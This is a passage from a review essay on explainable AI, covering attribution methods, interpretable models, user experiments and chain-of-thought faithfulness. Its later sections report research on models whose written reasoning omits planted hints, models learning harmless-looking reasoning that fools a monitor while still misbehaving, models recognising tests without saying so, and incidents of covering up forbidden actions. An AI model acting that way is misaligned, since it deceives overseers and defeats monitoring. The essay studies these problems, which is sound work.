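specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the test's lowest chance of recognising any model that behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of recognising any model that behaves in the second. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and no such test can score above 0.5 on one without falling below 0.5 on the other.

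The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value, or at least takes more than a few values. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the applicant is asking about, and that the possible models include functions that bend, as neural networks can. The theorem does not cover the loan formula, because the formula's inputs take only two values.

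The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

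These methods do describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but for the loan formula, three more runs would cover every other kind of applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely before choosing a method.

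*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that in the lender's records, the people with high incomes were exactly the people with steady jobs. Training might produce a model that relied on income or an equally accurate one that relied on the job. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and the job first for the other, so it would not be stable from one training run to the next. The lender could avoid this by ranking neither feature above the other, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

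These problems call for different remedies. Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to a network's weights, and LIME and SHAP could overlook race and gender. These are faults in particular methods, which researchers can try to repair or replace. Choosing between −12.5 and −30 instead requires a definition of what is being explained, because both numbers are right. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem involves both kinds of problem. It rules out a family of methods for one sort of question, but users cannot tell whether that matters until they have said what their question is.

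### Rudin's case for interpretable models

From the early evidence, Rudin (2018) drew the more radical conclusion that people should not use black boxes with added explanations for decisions such as bail or medical treatment when they could use interpretable models instead. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, appeared in a journal in 2019.

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user may not know which. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may not reflect how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it well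 using race, but it would be false to tell a defendant that race was the reason for the original model's prediction. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

The logical argument works against approximations of a whole model, but not against every post-hoc explanation. "With a high income, we would have approved you" is entirely true of the lender's model but far too short to replace it. Rudin's other objection, that explanations may leave out too much, applies better to this kind. The paper's example is a pair of saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them.

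Rudin also makes an empirical argument, calling it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and criticising DARPA's chart of the trade-off for using no data. Simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features in a table. Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors, with a model that has only three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is a trade secret, so this comparison provides little evidence about neural networks.

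A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the loan example. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between black boxes and interpretable models on FICO's data.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate. Together, these models are called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one interpretable model, though finding it may take much computation and expertise. Having so many good models also makes feature rankings unstable.

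On this basis, Rudin discusses banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would help settle whether an explanation is faithful, since an interpretable model is its own explanation. But a lender using an interpretable model would still have to decide what to tell the applicant.

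### The evidence on accuracy

Later studies mostly support Rudin on tables of data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 tasks in drug research, in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. It also reports a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study supports Rudin only partially, because it also did not find interpretable models inherently easier to explain. Krishna and colleagues were not testing Rudin's claim, but their results are relevant to it. On German credit data, a simple logistic regression was 74% accurate, a neural network 70% and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 75%. The test set contained only 200 people, so these differences mean little.

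*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It does not settle the question, because it compared the methods with one another and not with black boxes. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting numbers. No stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks, so a lender would have to try several methods. Methods that searched for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax".

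New designs may narrow any remaining accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network for tabular data that beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, though it was slightly less accurate than two tree-based black boxes on one dataset.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, language and genetic sequences, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a bird with typical parts from training photographs, and reports accuracy close to that of the black boxes they were derived from. This is promising for one kind of task, but it doesn't show that interpretable models can match large neural networks everywhere.

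### Medicine without explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, accept much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but, unlike Rudin, conclude that in much of medicine regulators should allow black boxes and stop asking for explanations of them.

They argue that a post-hoc explanation gives doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a system works. Small changes to an image can produce very different explanations, and after a mistake, an approximate explanation may keep investigators from finding the cause. Requiring every device to be explainable could also exclude the most accurate systems for reading scans or analysing genes.

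Instead, Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials that test how devices perform when their intended users operate them. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the approval process. Most AI devices had reached the American market without such trials, which weakens the comparison, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest letting doctors and patients vary the inputs and see how the output changes, which resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' repeated runs.

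They make an exception for decisions about fairness. For deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they prefer an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people should know the rules in advance. Lending is arguably more like rationing dialysis than reading a heart trace, since the applicant has a claim to fair treatment as well as to an accurate prediction.

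### Approximations as idealised models

Rudin and Babic and colleagues treat approximation as a defect, but scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space, yet it helps people understand why heated air expands. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this point to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, that methods such as LIME cannot truly explain a black box because they compute something different and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that an idealised model can give real understanding without matching its target perfectly or working in the same way.

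Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also rejects strict fidelity as the standard, but wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Without that distinction, anyone could excuse a false explanation by calling it an idealisation. Physicists can say when the ideal gas law fails, but someone reading a bar chart of attributions usually has no guide to when it fails.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends these methods as aids to scientists who use a model to study the world. They might use an attribution to find a hypothesis and then test it by experiment, which even Babic and colleagues consider reasonable. The paper leaves open how to measure faithfulness when the goal is to understand the world rather than the model.

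The linear fit to all four kinds of applicant, 35 + 30H + 20S, gets every score wrong by exactly five points, so Rudin's "must be wrong" is literally true of it. It is still useful as an idealisation to someone who wants a general picture of the lender, because it correctly shows that income matters more than employment on average. But it would mislead an applicant with only a steady job, because it wrongly predicts that they would get a loan.

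## Do explanations help people? Experiments from 2018 to 2026

Fleisher's defence of methods such as LIME depends on people understanding a model better after they see a simplified picture of it. Only experiments with people can show whether they do, and whether explanations bring the other benefits DARPA hoped for, appropriate trust and better decisions. DARPA's teams found it easier to please users than to improve their decisions. From 2018, other researchers tested for these benefits with comparisons designed to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice that comes with it.

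### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so showing people its weights was a completely faithful explanation.

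The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and they saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' predictions were almost always identical, so differences in behaviour between the groups with a model should come from how the researchers presented it.

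For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency worked by DARPA's "mental model" measure. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

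The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced this apartment. Participants who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box, even though they had the best chance of noticing the problem. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants without a model estimated its price best, and those who saw the weights did worst.

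A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm reappeared, but it essentially vanished when participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

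These experiments involved lay people and one kind of model, so the results may not apply to experts. But they cast doubt on the sequence that DARPA's psychologists described, in which a better mental model leads to better performance. They also show a limit of Rudin's proposal. An interpretable model guarantees a faithful explanation, but people can still use the model badly.

### Data scientists who misread the charts

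In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in American census data and asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model trained on it. For example, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model predict unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

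Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP to explain a black box. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, and only four of the 11 questioned the spike at 38. One who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

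Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the rest, but no less confidence in the explanations, and they rated the model just as ready for use. For any given chart, at most 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe what the score represented, and about half did not understand it at all. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP. More experienced data scientists also read the charts better and were more cautious about deploying the model.

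*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations with people. In these studies too, explanations tended to increase participants' sense that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers measured it objectively. The effects on trust were also mixed.

### Beating both the person and the AI

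By 2020, many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, people identified deceptive reviews 51.1% of the time when working alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so 87.0% of the time. The help improved people's accuracy, but leaving the decision to the AI would have improved it more.

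When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores. Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applicants correctly and a model judges 90% correctly. If the officer adopts the model's answer in randomly chosen cases, accuracy in those cases will rise from 70% to 90% on average. An explanation that makes the officer more trusting will therefore look like a success, even if it gives no clue about which answers are wrong. If the officer and the model are both right 70% of the time, adopting the model's answers at random won't improve accuracy on average. The explanation then has to help the officer tell good advice from bad, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

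Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

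On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw LIME's highlights scored 88%, which was not significantly different. No explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so the quality of the highlights was probably not the main problem.

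The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the lesson from DARPA's programme that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot its mistakes.

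*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment on a task with two possible answers. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining them gave no further benefit.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom consider the content of each explanation because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses encourage doctors to reconsider a diagnosis.

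The analysis covered 199 people. They looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, which estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In the designs meant to make people think, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

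| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The new designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on those questions, and the new designs did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that people who used the new designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, following wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant reduction.

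People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. A company that chose between these designs by user satisfaction, one of DARPA's five measures, might therefore pick one that protects people less well. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the stricter measure. The improvement among others, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

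Every group in the experiment that had the AI could also see explanations, so the results don't show how much of the excessive reliance came from the explanations and how much from the AI's suggestions.

### The average effect and the exceptions

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support Bansal and colleagues' main finding. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues found that people given AI advice with explanations performed better than people given no help, but no better than people given the advice alone. A 2026 meta-analysis of 4,589 participants found that explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

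More persuasive explanations do not seem to help people make more accurate decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations of varying persuasiveness for an AI's predictions. People relied on the predictions more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on correct ones, and their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and their timing more variable, which could matter in an emergency.

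Results differ between tasks, which these averages don't show. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages, so researchers can measure the effect of each within a single decision. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

One difference is whether people can learn how reliable the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that, on average, people with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses those studies. Explanations tended to go with better joint performance if participants also learned whether each decision had been correct, and with worse performance if they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that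 feedback made the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave such feedback after every review, and their teams performed better than the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve performance further.

Another difference is how much work it takes to check an answer. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed wrong answers less often. A bar chart of a loan applicant's Shapley shares shows the officer how the model reached a score of 40, but it doesn't let the officer check whether the applicant would repay.

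*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a success that fits this account. Factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays made better decisions when a heatmap accompanied the AI's prediction. A heatmap directs attention to a place that a trained person can examine immediately. This could help even if the heatmap misrepresented how the model had found the defect, so an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The apartment experiments showed that a faithful explanation can also fail to help.

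### How rarely researchers test the promise

Nauta and colleagues reported a far higher share of papers with user tests than Suh and colleagues did, mostly because the two groups counted different things.

| Count | Papers in the total | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues, main figure | 18,254 with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
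| Suh and colleagues, papers read and judged relevant | 237 that also had a phrase such as "user feedback" | 54% |

The last two shares refer to the same 128 papers. The total of 18,254 includes every paper that matched the search, even if it didn't introduce a method or claim to help users. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need broad tests with people. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, so tests with users are more relevant to their sample.

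The search also missed important experiments. It required a word such as "human" or "user" almost immediately before a word such as "experiment" or "evaluation". The abstract by Bansal and colleagues mentions "user studies" and the one by Buçinca and colleagues mentions "an experiment", but neither contains a phrase the search would have found. Both mention explainable AI, so they could have counted towards the 18,254 papers but not towards the 128. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a systematic review of experiments with people, included 229 papers, which also suggests 128 is too low.

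Suh and colleagues are less reliable on earlier work. They write that none of the 23 papers in Miller and colleagues' 2017 count included any empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues credited four with an evaluation involving people. Suh and colleagues give stronger evidence of a problem when they criticize the tests they read. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts or on students unlike the intended users.

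Each of these figures depends on which papers are counted as part of the field and what counts as a test, so none is the true rate for the whole field. Still, it is safe to say that most papers proposing an explanation method do not test it with users.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argued that part of the problem is what decision aids are designed to do. Most recommend one answer and then justify it, which leaves the user to accept or reject it. Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would help people compare several possible answers. The user decides which possibilities to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any.

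For example, a doctor might suspect that a patient has one of three diseases. An ordinary system would name the most likely disease and highlight the symptoms that support it. An evaluative system would show which symptoms support or count against each of the three, including the disease the doctor already favours. The proposal is less useful when there are only two possibilities, such as whether a borrower will repay or default, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

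Miller's proposal goes further than the design by Buçinca and colleagues, which asked people to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion. People could still adopt that suggestion without considering the alternatives. Evaluative AI also changes what the system explains. The user wants to know how the evidence bears on each disease, and explaining how the model chose one would only partly answer that.

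Tests of this idea have had mixed results so far. Le, Miller and colleagues tried a version of it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than participants who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence. Withholding a recommendation may force people to decide for themselves, but they won't necessarily read the evidence they are given instead.

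## Language models and a further change of meaning, 2022 to 2026

The models in most of these experiments produced only a prediction, so somebody had to add the explanation. Language models can write out reasons in ordinary sentences before they answer, which seems to be what users had been asking for. Meanwhile, a growing number of researchers were studying the internal workings of networks to find out how they compute their answers, under the name mechanistic interpretability. People have widened the meaning of "explanation" to include both the reasons a model writes and these researchers' findings.

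### Features and circuits

When a network processes an input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as one that appears whenever a text is about money, and call these patterns features. Elsewhere in machine learning, a feature is often an input, such as income. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, list the word among the field's ambiguous terms.

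A circuit is a group of components that can closely reproduce the whole network's performance on a narrow task. For example, a language model can continue the sequence ABABA because some components locate an earlier A and others attend to the letter after it, so the model predicts B. A circuit thus explains how a network performs a type of task, whereas a feature explains what information the network contains at some point. To check a proposed circuit, researchers can switch off a component, or replace its activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

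In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which suggests that it is meant for people who can read source code. Even if it succeeded completely, it might not help other people much. MYCIN's rules were readable from the start, but Clancey's students could not learn from them why a rule was good.

Success is also hard to judge, partly because researchers disagree about which parts of a network to describe. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate them. As with other post-hoc explanations, the second model may misrepresent the first. Cammarata now argues that the packing theory was wrong about that image model. In similar models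 with ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that neurons also looked confusing because researchers had mostly described what makes them fire, rather than what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributes the same word to each answer. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

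A readable result does not prove that a method works. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, much as some saliency maps did. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using standard statistics, found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions.

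### "Mechanistic" as a method and as a community

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which were attracting criticism. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use. In the narrow technical sense, the term covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that describes a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural. One covers work by a particular community, and the other covers all research on interpretability.

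The term, which first described a method, came to identify a community because of how that community developed. In 2021, Olah and his colleagues moved from image models to language models, which other researchers had been analysing with similar methods for years. Many newcomers joined because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums that the older community did not read, and the older community complained that they were rediscovering its results. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. As the new name attracted money and students, established researchers adopted it too.

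Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older community, so they are not neutral about who deserves credit. But their examples show that the technical boundary did not hold. Mechanistic interpretability now uses gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had coined the term to exclude. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* still describes the boundary as blurred.

Some philosophers and researchers want to return to a strict definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits the field to explanations of the model itself that are causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they refer to things really present in the network. This definition does not mention an audience, so it is almost the opposite of Leue and colleagues' definition, which requires an explanation to help a particular audience understand.

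### Why written reasoning may not be an explanation

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Writing it often improves the answer, and the text also looks like an account of how the model reached that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues object that researchers too often treat it as such an account. Almost a quarter of the recent papers they sampled did so.

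One of their examples is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. A model may write that the longest side is 16, then add 13 to the other two sides and give the correct perimeter of 30. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have corrected the mistake outside the text. In another example, researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined calculation with a kind of stored table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this description after it had answered, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

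Barez and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may arise because a network can compute an answer by several routes in parallel, while a text has to present one step after another. If a model both retrieves the fact that the square root of 144 is 12 and calculates it, deleting the calculation from the text may not change its answer.

They call written reasoning faithful only if it is sound, causally influences the answer, and discloses all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement is odd, because an accurate report of bad reasoning, such as that of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, would fail it. In Freiesleben and König's terms, the definition requires an explanation to be a justification as well. The other two requirements are closer to what most researchers mean by faithfulness.

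### Testing with planted hints

To test whether written reasoning discloses the cause of an answer, researchers need to know the cause, and they can plant one, as the LIME team did with the snow in its wolf pictures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 language models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint pointing to an answer, making 41,832 runs in total. Some hints suggested that a person favoured that answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. Young then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

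The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's results, a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size. The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for some kinds of hint the classifications agreed little better than chance.

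Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and may leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that researchers who use tests of this kind mistake an incomplete account for an unfaithful one. Any short text about a large computation has to leave things out. They applied other measures to reasoning that counted as unfaithful on the hint test, and for some models more than half of it counted as faithful on those measures.

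Much of this dispute depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, and a loan officer adds the note "I would refuse this one" to an application. The model refuses the application and writes that the applicant's income is low. If it would have approved the same application without the note, income cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. An answer to "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" that omits the note is seriously misleading. But low income may still have contributed to the refusal, so the model's explanation is incomplete rather than wholly false.

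### Which steps matter?

Written reasoning can mention the right cause of an answer and still have little effect on that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore separates three properties of written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Young's test mainly measures completeness.

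In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps in a language model's solution affect its answer. They had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step and counted how often the model reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it was looking for an error. One of these sentences made no difference, but the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

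Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and other language models were poor at picking them out from the text. Even after training for the task, they did well only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important in familiar kinds of problem, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better. The remaining steps were not necessarily useless, because a step can be logically essential and still score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

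Du and colleagues also tested the effect of a planted hint on one small model, using 100 moral dilemmas. Without the hint, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step. With it, 15% did, which suggests that the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. In those cases, even a sentence that mentioned the hint had no effect on the answer. Such a sentence would count as an honest acknowledgement in Young's test, but it would report the cause of the answer without contributing to it.

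A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a doctor can use textbook reasoning to check a diagnosis, even if the model really reached it by matching similar cases. They worry that this encourages too much trust, and recommend keeping written reasoning for communication while using other methods to verify it. As Young notes, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can also help people monitor a model without mirroring the whole computation. For example, a plan to cheat on a task is valuable evidence even if the text leaves out much else. But Baker and colleagues also found that when training rewards reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor, models can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and go on misbehaving, so such training can destroy the reasoning's value as evidence.

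### Anthropic's change of priorities

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this is one reason the Anthropic team has turned from full explanation to safety work. The team now puts more effort into detecting misbehaviour that does not show up in a model's text, and into finding the causes of incidents such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It still does some basic research on how models work.

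Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither announcement proves that full explanation is impossible, and Cammarata is more optimistic about it than before. Shone and Dunlap published their work on neurons, done during an Anthropic fellowship, ten days before Lindsey's update.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can be useful without explaining a whole network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. They call the descriptions explanations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two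 models could in principle hide information in the wording, much as Jacovi and Goldberg feared a model could hide its verdict in the positions of selected words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its text.

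An auditor can use such a description as a lead, even if it covers a tiny part of the computation. Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid, and these teams are returning to that purpose, though the faults they look for now include deception. Amodei had hoped that looking inside models would also help people set limits on the models' behaviour, and named finance among the high-stakes fields where opacity prevents the use of AI. Setting such limits would reassure a lender about its model, but would not by itself give a refused applicant any reasons for the decision.

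### What is explained, to whom, and how people judge it

| Practice | What is explained | Main audience | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Usually one output | Often unspecified | Agreement with the model |
| Human-computer interaction | Whatever the user asks about | The user | The user understands more or decides better |
| The GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | A decision about a person | That person | The person can contest the decision, and the reasons are the ones actually applied |
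| Mechanistic interpretability | A network's features and abilities | Researchers | Changing a component has the predicted effect |
| Written reasoning | One answer | Users, and staff who monitor the model | The text discloses what drove the answer, or helps people detect misbehaviour |
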